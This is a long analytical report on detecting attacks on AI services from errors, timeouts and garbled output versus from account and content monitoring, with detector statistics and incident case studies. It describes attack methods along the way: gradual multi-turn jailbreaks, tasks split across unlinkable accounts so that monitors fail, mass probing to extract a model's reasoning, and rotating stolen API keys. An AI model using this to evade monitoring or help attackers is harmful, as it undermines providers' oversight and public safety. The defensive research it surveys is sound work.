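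A model stuck in a loop is easier to detect. The detector in *Breaking the Loop* (2025) monitors the model's internal activity, which becomes very similar from one step to the next as the text repeats. It was right 95.24% of the time, with a false positive rate of 2.59%. Each check took 0.36 milliseconds on average, while GPT-4o takes roughly 14 to 25 milliseconds to write a token. An operator could therefore run the detector throughout an answer without slowing the answer much.

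But a false positive rate of 2.59% would mean about 26,000 false alarms for every million normal answers. Even a correct alarm shows only that the model is repeating itself, which can happen without any attack. The detector also needs access to the model's internal activity, so a company that rents a model through an API can't normally use it.

Elastic's rule for this kind of attack, *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service*, is simpler. It raises an alert when an Azure resource, such as one company's deployment of a model, receives at least ten requests in a minute with an average length of 5,000 or more. Elastic gives the rule a medium score of 47. It would be suited to detecting an attacker who floods a service with long prompts, but the prompts in *ReasoningBomb*'s own attack averaged only 375 tokens, less than a page of text, and caused more computation than any of the longer prompts.

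These detectors work from the prompt, the answer, the volume of requests or the model's internal activity, and none uses the timeout itself as the alarm. A timeout can be a reason for an operator to run such a check, but there are no published figures for how often a timeout on an AI service comes from an attack.

### Empty, garbled and repetitive answers

Elastic also has a rule for empty answers, one kind of malformed output. *Azure OpenAI Insecure Output Handling* raises an alert when an Azure resource returns ten or more empty answers with a success code within an hour. Elastic treats these answers as a possible sign that someone is exploiting the way a system handles a model's output, for example to leak data or run code. It gives the rule a low risk score of 21.

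The low score seems right, because Elastic lists many innocent causes, including tests, network problems, brief outages and programs that do not expect a reply. Content filtering may be another innocent cause. Filtered answers on Azure normally come back empty, so the rule could count a working safety check as a suspicious failure.

Elastic's recommended response is much more drastic than the score. In a guide it produced with generative AI and then reviewed, Elastic tells operators to isolate the affected resource immediately, for instance by temporarily disabling the API. An airline that followed this advice could take its chatbot offline because of ten blank replies. The rule also counts blank replies per resource, not per user, so the alert does not show who caused them.

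There is little public evidence that garbled or repetitive output has accompanied real attacks. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* lists requests for endless repetition among the ways to exhaust a service, and *Chatter Attack* shows that hostile prompts can leave an answer unfinished. Both cover methods that researchers have studied, and neither documents an operator tracing strange output to an intruder.

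Attackers might also deliberately corrupt the format of a model's output. Applications often pass this output to other software, which expects it in a certain form. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, from the security consultancy NCC Group, describes how an attacker could exploit this to make the system misread the output and reveal sensitive data. The attack is plausible, but NCC Group presents it as a scenario rather than an incident. An unreadable tool call could be a trace of a failed attempt, though ordinary faults also produce unreadable tool calls.

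The evidence for treating malformed output as a sign of an attack is much weaker than the evidence for validation errors. Sysdig explained why the intruders wanted a particular error and showed the log entry it left, but nobody seems to have published a comparable case in which garbled text led to the discovery of an attack.

### No published precision

Neither Elastic nor Sysdig reports the precision of these rules in real use, and no independent study appears to have measured it. An operator who installs the rule for validation errors therefore can't tell from public information whether one alert in two will be a real attack or one in a thousand.

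Elastic's *Behind the tags* explains how the company uses telemetry, the usage data its software sends back, to grade 1,781 rules each month on qualities such as noise and speed. The rule on denied models is labelled "Noise: Low", while the June 2026 rule on denied attempts to unlock a model is labelled "Noise: Unknown". Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026), which counts successful calls, is labelled "Noise: Medium", and Elastic concedes that ordinary chat applications will exceed any fixed threshold.

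These labels help a security team decide which rules to turn on first, but they do not include the share of alerts that came from real attacks. A rule that seldom fires adds little work for analysts even if all its alerts are false.

*ReasoningBomb* and *Breaking the Loop* give detection and false positive rates for prompts that researchers chose. These figures are not enough to calculate precision in a real service, because precision also depends on the service's base rate of attacks, which laboratory tests cannot measure.

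*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) did this kind of work for ordinary network security, in collaboration with a company that monitors other organisations' networks. It compared alerts from two of the company's largest customers with the company's incident reports, to separate the rules that had helped to find real incidents from those that mostly produced noise. The same comparison for Elastic's Bedrock rules would need an operator willing to share both its alerts and its analysts' conclusions about each one.

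## The case that most failures are not attacks

Sceptics expect rules like Elastic's and Sysdig's to have very low precision. They argue that if attackers are rare, even an accurate rule will mostly flag innocent users. They also point to the records of engineers who repair online services, which are full of timeouts, crashes and garbled answers that no attacker caused.

### Why rare attacks make most alarms false

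Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, developed the statistical argument at Chalmers University of Technology. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), he argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. He expanded the argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

Axelsson's first example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that almost all positive results are false alarms. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring how rare a condition is when interpreting a test result.

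The same calculation, which uses Bayes' theorem, gives the precision of a security alarm:

precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and f is the false positive rate. The numerator is the share of all cases that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and raise one. When b is tiny, 1 − b is almost 1, so precision depends mostly on how f compares with b.

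Axelsson applied this to a small site with a few dozen computers that write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that caught every attack and flagged 1 innocent record in 100,000 would have a precision of 66%. If it caught 70% of attacks, precision would fall only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, precision would drop to about 2% even with perfect detection.

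Axelsson worried about how people would react to such a detector. Nobody had tested this in computer security, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting an alarm if half its warnings were false. He mentions old advice to burglars to tackle the alarm during working hours, when the guards are used to it going off for no reason.

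Published tests gave his argument some support. The only study he could use on anomaly detectors reported false alarm rates at least ten times higher than his example allowed. The best detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the target, though he doubted the results would hold elsewhere. He also called his base rate subjective and said nobody had yet proved that detectors could not meet the target.

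### A hundred probers among a million accounts

To apply the formula to an invented example, suppose an AI service has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them are probing it. A rule based on failures catches 80% of those accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It raises 80 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, a precision of about 0.8%.

At ten minutes per alarm, an analyst would need 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks, to check them all. A better detection rate would hardly help, since catching all 100 probers would raise precision only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise precision to about 7%. For half the alarms to be true, the rule could flag only about one in 12,500 honest accounts.

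An account flagged by the alarm is about 80 times as likely to be a prober as an account picked at random, but it is still more than 99% likely to be innocent. An operator who suspended every flagged account would mostly punish honest customers.

Nobody has published the real base rate for an AI service, and it could be much higher or lower than 1 in 10,000. The assumed false positive rate is not especially pessimistic, though, since the detector in *Breaking the Loop* had a higher rate.

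### Why anomaly detectors do worse outside the laboratory

Eleven years after Axelsson's first paper, researchers had proposed many anomaly detectors for computer networks, but few organisations used them. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new, which is what anomaly detection requires.

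They also thought that intrusion detection was an unusually hard setting. Each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and each missed attack can do serious damage, whereas a shop that recommends the wrong book loses little. Good training data is scarce, partly because real traffic contains private information. Normal traffic also varies far more than people expect, especially over short periods, so a detector has no stable baseline to compare it with.

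Another of Sommer and Paxson's reasons, which they called the semantic gap, applies directly to failures. A detector reports that something is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is hostile. An error spike on an AI service may be a true statistical anomaly and still come from a customer's new software release. Their last concern was that researchers without realistic data cannot tell how a detector would perform on a live network.

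They wrote about network traffic. They advised researchers to choose a narrow target and to understand in detail why a detector raises each alarm, but they did not conclude that anomaly detection was hopeless.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

Even experienced engineers can mistake a fault for an attack. Cloudflare's network sits in front of many websites and online services, including Anthropic's API. On November 18, 2025, it began returning 5xx errors on a huge scale. In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, published the same day, the company's chief executive traces the errors to a file that had grown too big (Prince, 2025).

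One of Cloudflare's products uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model reads a file of "features", the traits of a request that it bases the score on, and a database query rebuilds this file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query did not specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate rows. Cloudflare's software had room for 200 features and normally used about 60. The duplicates pushed the file over the limit, and the software crashed.

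The errors then came and went, which made the cause harder to find. Engineers were updating the database in stages, and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on a part they had already updated. Every five minutes, the network could receive a good file or a bad one, so it would recover and then fail again. Prince calls this very unusual behaviour for an internal error.

Cloudflare's team at first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many computers flood a target with traffic. The company had recently faced a series of very large ones from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices, and staff wondered in their internal chat whether this was another. Then Cloudflare's status page went down too. This was a coincidence, but because the page runs on another company's systems, some of the team thought an attacker might be targeting both.

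By 13:37, about two hours after the first errors, the team was confident that the file was the cause. It stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and had most traffic flowing again by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06. Prince states that no cyberattack or other malicious activity caused the errors, directly or indirectly.

The Cloudflare case makes it harder to generalise from Lambert's DNS server. These errors were normally rare at Cloudflare, as crashes were on the DNS server, and a sudden rise in them did mean that something was wrong. But their rarity could not show whether the cause was hostile. Lambert had exploit code, while the suspicion at Cloudflare came from the odd timing of the errors and an unrelated failure. The response code was a better clue, though not proof either way. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors networks from outside, observed that the 500 errors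 indicated servers failing to process requests rather than trouble reaching them.

The same file also caused two different sets of symptoms. Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older proxy, the software that handles their traffic, to a newer one. Customers on the newer proxy got 5xx errors. Those on the older proxy got no errors, but every request received a bot score of zero, so customers whose rules blocked bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors. An analyst looking at the older proxy would have seen what looked like a wave of bots being correctly blocked.

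### Garbled answers caused by three bugs

Malformed output can also spread through an AI service without an attacker. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), attributes the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The first bug, introduced on August 5, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. If one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

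The second bug was a wrong setting on some of the servers that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who wrote in English could get Thai or Chinese characters in reply, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 from August 25 to September 2.

The third bug was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip. The bug sometimes removed the most probable next token from consideration. Whether it did so depended on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

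Repeating a suspicious prompt does not reliably show whether it is an attack, because a harmless prompt may also trigger a bug only occasionally.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it opened an investigation in early September, about a month after the first bug appeared. Its tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Each bug also had different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints were what the company called a "confusing mix of reports", as quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

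Privacy rules slowed the work further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not reported as feedback, according to a passage quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). Rules like these could also stop an analyst from reading the prompt behind a garbled answer.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar problem in Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers. A bug released on March 26, 2026 repeatedly deleted the model's record of its own reasoning. Claude became forgetful and repetitive and made odd tool choices. Anthropic needed over a week to confirm the cause, and had trouble telling the early complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback.

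### Everyday failures in AI services

These were exceptional, but AI services also fail constantly in smaller ways. The best recent figures come from Datadog, which sells monitoring software and can see the model calls of more than a thousand customers. Its *State of AI Engineering* reports that 5% of calls to language models returned an error in February 2026 and 2% in March.

Rate limits caused 60% of the errors in February and almost a third in March, but they don't count as failures under the definitions used here. Excluding them, the error rate was about 2% in February and just under 1.5% in March. At those rates, a legitimate program that makes a few hundred calls a day should get several errors daily. The total error rate, including rate limits, also fell by more than half in a month, so a detector calibrated to February's rate would have been out of date in March.

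The sheer number of calls makes false alarms a problem. Datadog counted nearly 8.4 million rate-limit errors in March, which implies more than 25 million errors of all kinds and over a billion calls. A rule that judged each call separately and wrongly flagged only 1 in 100,000, Axelsson's very demanding standard, would raise more than 10,000 false alarms a month.

Datadog did not try to separate attackers from honest users, and its customers are not a representative sample of the market. Two studies from Microsoft give more detail on causes. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and sorted the serious ones by root cause.

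| Root cause | Share of serious incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Faulty chips produced gibberish |
| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up too few copies of a model |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | The software accepted a badly formed dataset |
| Customers' usage | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overloaded a processor |
| Operating errors | 12.7% | Staff used expired credentials |

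*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examines 156 serious incidents at Microsoft between April and June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the program that runs the model, and 40% of those were timeouts. In one case, a speech model under heavy load produced malformed output that caused errors in other software. Almost half of all the incidents ended while engineers only monitored them, so many error spikes were over before anyone could have investigated a suspect.

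Neither study has a category for attacks. That suggests attacks were not a common cause, but it also means the engineers could not have classified an incident as one. In Ranganathan and colleagues' scheme, an attack that exhausted a server's memory would count as "resource exhaustion". Ranganathan and colleagues describe traffic with unusually high settings that overwhelmed some models, but they do not say who sent it or why. Chen and colleagues do mention a malicious user who got around a limit on request size before engineers found and blocked them. In another of their cases, a single user's request overloaded the service, and the engineers only slowed that customer down.

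Chen and colleagues also found that about 11% of the incidents that automatic monitors reported for generative AI services were false alarms. That precision of about 89% is much higher than in the invented example, but the monitors only had to detect that something was broken, which happens often. A detector that had to pick out the failures caused by attackers would face a much lower base rate, which helps to explain the sceptics' position.

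Companies that run open models on their own computers seem to have the same experience. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) analysed 705 failures reported by users of open models and found that they came mainly from the surrounding software, its configuration and its deployment, and less often from flaws in the models.

### Honest programs that look like probers

Agents make it harder to tell attacks from ordinary failures. An agent is a program in which a model takes a series of steps, such as searching a database and then sending an email. Many agents automatically retry failed steps, so an agent doing legitimate work can produce the same pattern of errors as an attacker.

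*When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of agent software for loops that might never end. Three kinds made up 47 of its findings, or 69.1%: unlimited retries, unlimited tool calls, and conversations between agents with no limit on turns. In one project, a program asks a model for a plan and asks again whenever it can't read the answer, with no limit on the number of attempts. If the model keeps returning malformed plans, a customer who has done nothing wrong could send it an endless stream of requests.

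These findings are faults in code, so they do not show how often such loops occur in practice. But Datadog describes a related problem in live services. Agents that hit a rate limit retry, which adds load and causes more errors, until a brief shortage of capacity becomes a lasting failure. To the operator, this can look like an attempt to exhaust the service.

A complaint on Microsoft's support forum shows how suspicious an ordinary customer can look. In *Frequent Instability Across all LLM Models*, Hastings (2026) reported that even simple requests such as "tell me a joke" timed out after 600 seconds on several models. He also got 503 errors, and the content filter blocked answers about source code for no reason he could find. His software automatically retried failed requests.

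The log for this account would have contained repeated timeouts, server errors, blocks and retries across several models, and rules like Elastic's might well have flagged it. A Microsoft moderator thought a capacity shortage or regional fault had probably caused the timeouts, and recommended more retries. The moderator based this on known problems and had not investigated the account, but another customer reported the same symptoms.

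### Searching a smaller group

People who favour using failures as evidence have a good answer to the statistical argument. They can point out that nobody has to search all the accounts. If the operator in the invented example can pick out 10,000 accounts that include all 100 probers, the same rule produces 80 true alarms and 99 false ones, a precision of about 45%. Checking every alarm at ten minutes each would take about 30 hours.

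Lambert narrowed his search of Windows crash reports in much the same way, as did Elastic with its rule for users with long-term keys. Sommer and Paxson also advise choosing a narrow target.

However, the improvement depends on two assumptions. The operator must know something that separates probers from other users before looking at their errors, and the honest users in the smaller group must make no more errors than anyone else. The second assumption can easily fail. For example, new accounts may be a sensible place to look for attackers, but new customers are still learning to write valid requests. The table shows how the invented figures change when either assumption is wrong.

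| Accounts searched | Probers among them | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10,000, with more errors by honest users | 100 | 5% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 10,000, with half the probers left out | 50 | 1% | 40 | About 100 | 29% |

Even the worst of the smaller searches is far more precise than a search of every account. But in the last row the operator catches only 40 of the 100 probers, and cannot tell from the alarms that 50 others were never in the group. Which probers fall outside the group depends on how the operator chose it. A search of new accounts would miss a thief using credentials stolen from an established company. An attacker who learned what the operator was looking for could also stay outside the group.

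Operators can also wait for more evidence before they act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise between responding to every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector useless. If the operator in the example searched all 1,000,000 accounts but acted only after a second alarm on the same account, and the two alarms were independent, the operator would act on 64 true cases and about 100 false ones, a precision of 39%.

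In practice the alarms would rarely be independent. A program with a wrong setting or an endless retry loop will set off the second alarm for the same reason as the first, and probably the third and fourth too. Waiting for more alarms would also miss an intruder who needs only one rejected request, like the intruders in Sysdig's first case.

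## The case for monitoring accounts and content instead

A third group of engineers and researchers accepts that most failures are innocent, and sees little point in searching for the few that attackers cause. They would leave error rates to the staff who repair the service, and look for attackers in what people ask for and what their accounts do over time. A timeout reflects the state of the server, but a request to make malware harder to detect is evidence about the person who sent it, even if the server crashes.

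### From a flagged message to a banned account

Microsoft's abuse monitoring weighs both the frequency and the severity of harmful content. Either measure can mislead by itself. A single message that a classifier rates as highly harmful could come from a novelist, and forty rated mildly harmful could come from a hospital asking about injuries. Forty rated highly harmful from one account are much harder to explain as legitimate use. Neither measure depends on whether the service was working.

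Microsoft's *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* describes a report for business customers on potentially abusive users, which lists those whose behaviour led to blocked content. Like Elastic's rule on guardrail violations, the report is based on blocks, so it should not include a user whose requests only time out.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gives the fullest public description of what happens after a company suspects an account. Anthropic's investigators look for other accounts that belong to the same person or organisation. In one case they traced an account's logins to proxies (servers that relay traffic and hide its origin) that a banned group of accounts had also used. They then ban all the linked accounts and, because they expect the same people to return, build automated detection from how those accounts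 behaved. Anthropic can also require the owner of a suspicious account to verify their identity, and bans the account if they fail.

People and software share this work. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it credits both automated safeguards and its investigators with finding them.

### What led Anthropic to four operations

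The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. It does not attribute the discovery of any of these operations to a timeout, a crash or an error spike.

One of the biology cases began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, in ways that could help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. The investigators connected the request to a platform that let dozens of life scientists access AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service.

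OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban, and Anthropic then found an account that was writing Kenyan political tweets in batches of exactly 50. The tweets praised a minister and attacked the opposition, and the user wanted them to look like the views of ordinary Kenyans. Writing tweets in batches of 50 would not cause an error. A tip from outside researchers similarly exposed a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

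A third case shows why the history of an account can matter more than any one message. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tender documents, apparently for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic says each request seemed "individually mundane". The purpose was clear only from other work on the same account, including briefings that described the purchases as a way to evade European trade controls. Anthropic does not explain what first drew its attention to the account.

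The largest operation involved illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers without permission. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to people affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed 16 million exchanges to three other laboratories, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

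At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. A busy legitimate program could easily match the average of fewer than 900 per account, so the campaign stood out only when the accounts were viewed together. Anthropic looks for such groups in metadata (information about requests and accounts other than the text itself) and runs classifiers designed to detect attempts to extract a model's abilities. It does not specify which of these methods exposed the Alibaba campaign.

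The report's clearest example of probing may be from another distillation campaign. A laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, to learn which would get Claude to reveal its reasoning. Claude or its safeguards rejected the vast majority, and the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the techniques that worked. An operator might have noticed the test by counting rejections, but not by counting system failures, because the requests caused none.

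### How much the cases prove

The cases show that Anthropic can find serious attackers without relying on failures, but they are weaker evidence that failures would not have helped. In many of them, Anthropic attributes the discovery only to "internal investigations" or "internal detections", which could cover almost any method. It also chose the cases because they were notable or novel, so they are not a fair sample of its work.

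A team that searches content will also mostly find people whose content gives them away. Three Iranian operators, for example, hid their locations with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles. Anthropic has no list of the operations it missed, whereas Microsoft could at least check its 2008 crash reports against the attackers' own logs.

These attackers also wanted a working service for weeks or months, so they had good reason to avoid errors. Someone testing a stolen key or trying to exhaust a server does not have that reason. The report is good evidence about people who misuse a model's answers, but much weaker evidence about people who attack the software around the model.

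OpenAI's reports have a similar emphasis, but they give more weight to activity outside the company's own platform. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), presents case studies of romance scams, other frauds and covert influence operations. The summary, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), explains that attackers typically combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models at different stages. A company that studies only its own accounts therefore sees only part of an operation. This makes tips like the one about Kenya valuable, because error logs can't provide the same information.

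### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Checking queries for harmful content does not catch an attack in which each query is harmless. For example, someone who wants to fool an image classifier may send thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture until the classifier mislabels one. The copies look suspicious only when viewed together.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector for attacks that send a series of similar images. The detector stores each user's recent queries and uses a neural network to convert every image into a list of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. It then measures the average distance between a new image's list and the 50 closest lists from the same user. If that distance is too small, the detector flags the query, and the operator can close the account.

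They tested the detector on small images against two existing attacks.

| Attack | Average queries per success | Average detections per success |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 |

Both attacks always succeeded in the end, but each set off an alarm about once every 51 queries. That is almost as often as the design allows, since the detector needs 50 earlier images for a comparison. If the operator closed an account at every alarm, an attacker would need at least 200 accounts to fool the classifier once. The attack would still be possible, but it would be expensive if new accounts cost something. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also tried attacks designed to evade the detector, which were harder to detect but still caused at least 100 detections on average.

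The false positive rate is less convincing. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them in random order. A random mixture of frogs, lorries and aeroplanes contains few near-duplicates, but a real customer might send every frame of a video. Even at 0.1%, an honest customer who sent 10,000 images would set off about ten alarms, and they accept that a real service may need a lower rate. The detector also cannot catch an attacker who prepares the altered image on a different model.

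A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) found that designers usually chose this balance by hand, keeping settings that worked well in tests. The paper also derived upper limits on the share of attacks that a broad class of these detectors can catch.

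Later researchers adapted the idea to language models, where the danger lies more in answers that can be combined than in queries that look alike. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a defence that stores a user's past queries and answers and blocks the user once the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Other systems compare activity across accounts. One groups similar conversations from different users and flags suspicious groups for closer inspection. Another, TwinGate, ignores account details and compares the apparent purpose of each new request with earlier requests from all users. A decision about one request can carry over to the next.

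### Attacks spread over a conversation

An attacker can also start with harmless questions and move towards a harmful one over several messages. A filter that checks each message separately may miss this because no single message contains enough evidence to flag. Several detectors published in 2026 therefore add up the evidence as the conversation goes on.

*SafeDream* (2026) does this with CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), a statistical method from 1954. A model first estimates the risk of each message. The detector converts the estimate to log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the message is harmful divided by the probability that it is not. It then updates a running total:

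G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + Λ(t) − κ)

Here G(t) is the total after message t, Λ(t) is the log-odds for that message, and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. The total starts at zero and never falls below it. In a harmless conversation, Λ(t) stays close to κ and the total stays near zero. In an attack, each message adds a little, and the detector raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

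Suppose harmless messages score −4 on average, which corresponds to a risk of about 2%, and the alarm threshold is 6. An attacker whose messages each score −2.5, a risk of about 8%, adds 1.5 to the running total with each message and sets off the alarm on the fourth. No sensible filter would block a single message for an 8% risk. But a security researcher whose honest questions also score −2.5 would set off the alarm on the fourth message too, because the method detects a persistent difference from the average user, not the reason for it.

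*Peak + Accumulation* (2026) argues that averaging the messages' risk scores is the wrong approach, because the average can never exceed the riskiest message's score, however long the attack lasts. Its formula instead adds together the highest risk in the conversation, how persistently risk appears, and how many different kinds appear. The paper tested this formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations.

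Running the same detector with and without a user's earlier messages shows most clearly how much the history helps. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) made this comparison, scoring each message first alone and then together with the earlier ones. Adding the history cut false alarms by more than half and slightly reduced missed attacks.

Other detectors read the model's internal activity instead of the text. *Latent Adversarial Detection* (Kulkarni, 2026) measured how far this activity moves from one message to the next and found that it moves further in attacks than in ordinary conversations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes small classifiers that Google researchers trained on a Gemini model's internal activity to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Google now uses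 classifiers based on this work in its public service.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged | Test conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Peak + Accumulation* | 90.8% | 1.2% | Collected attack prompts and real chats |
| *Contrastive Prototype Structures*, each message alone | 93.7% | 51.2% | An existing collection of multi-turn attacks |
| *Contrastive Prototype Structures*, with history | 95.8% | 22.0% | The same collection |
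| Kulkarni | 89.4% | 2.4% | A mixture of synthetic and real chats |
| Kramár and colleagues | 73.8% | 11.5% | Synthetic chats about cybersecurity |

These figures can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tests differ. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some collections count every attempted attack and others count only successful ones. The harmless conversations also differ. Kramár and colleagues used ones that closely resemble attacks, which makes their test much harder than one with everyday chats.

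Detectors can also fail on conversations unlike their training data. A detector that Kulkarni trained only on synthetic conversations flagged 99.1% of harmless real ones. Adding real conversations to the training data solved most of the problem, so an operator would need labelled conversations from its own users.

Monitoring content also has the base-rate problem. If one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, less than 1% of the alarms from *Peak + Accumulation* would be correct, about the same as for the hypothetical rule based on failures. But content is more useful once an alarm has been raised, because an analyst who opens a flagged conversation can often see what the user wanted, while an analyst who opens a timeout learns only that the request timed out.

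### When an account is not a person

Account-level monitoring works best when each account belongs to one person and each person has one account. Attackers can break either condition, by sharing an account or by using several.

Some attackers use many accounts. For instance, a man in Bangladesh who mass-produced fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, sends them from accounts that the service cannot connect, and combines the answers elsewhere.

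The request log alone may not reveal an attack split across several accounts. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a task. They could belong to one attacker or to three strangers who each have a legitimate reason for the request. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both cases, a monitor cannot tell them apart, however intelligent it is. It must either let the attacker through or block the three strangers.

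A defence is still possible if honest users keep the same recognisable accounts, because an attacker's new accounts then stand out. This fails if many honest users are also new, or if the attacker can keep trying. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, including versions of TwinGate and the system that groups conversations. They allowed each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same information and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Every defence either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the attacks. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

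The result assumes that the operator has no independent way to connect the accounts. Anthropic can often connect them, for instance through shared proxies. Sun and colleagues also suggest reliable identity checks or a cost for each new account. The same cost made the 2019 image detector useful.

Resellers create the opposite problem, since many people may share one account. Anthropic found an account that had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days and served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer had used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. A score for the account combines all these customers' activity, so it doesn't describe any one of them.

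Stolen accounts are harder still, because their history is genuine. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations. The hacktivist switched between keys so that the traffic blended in with the real owners' traffic. If the operator bans a stolen account, it cuts off the victim, and the thief moves on to another key.

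Even when a company bans the right person, the ban may not last. The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access within days of Anthropic's ban in May. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) likewise describes the return of a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other companies' models.

### Unread prompts and wrongful bans

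Content monitoring depends on having the content, and some customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, but the platform for life scientists used such a service to hide what its users were doing. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology models will require at least some retention, along with checks on the identity of users and their institutions.

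Where a provider does keep prompts, the retention period limits how slow an attack the monitor can detect. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Simon, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support forum, quotes an earlier privacy page that gave a maximum of 30 days and asks whether this still applied after Microsoft removed the wording. A monitor with 30 days of prompts could not connect two halves of a task sent two months apart.

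Retention also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. According to Anthropic, some Chinese laboratories secretly passed their own users' conversations to Claude. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people who thought they were using a different model. Anthropic learned about these people while investigating the laboratories.

Mistaken bans are the least documented part of the process. Anthropic reports how many accounts it banned in various operations, but not how many it banned wrongly or how many owners appealed. Several of its biology cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. It banned some of them for using Claude from unsupported countries, which is much easier to establish than intent.

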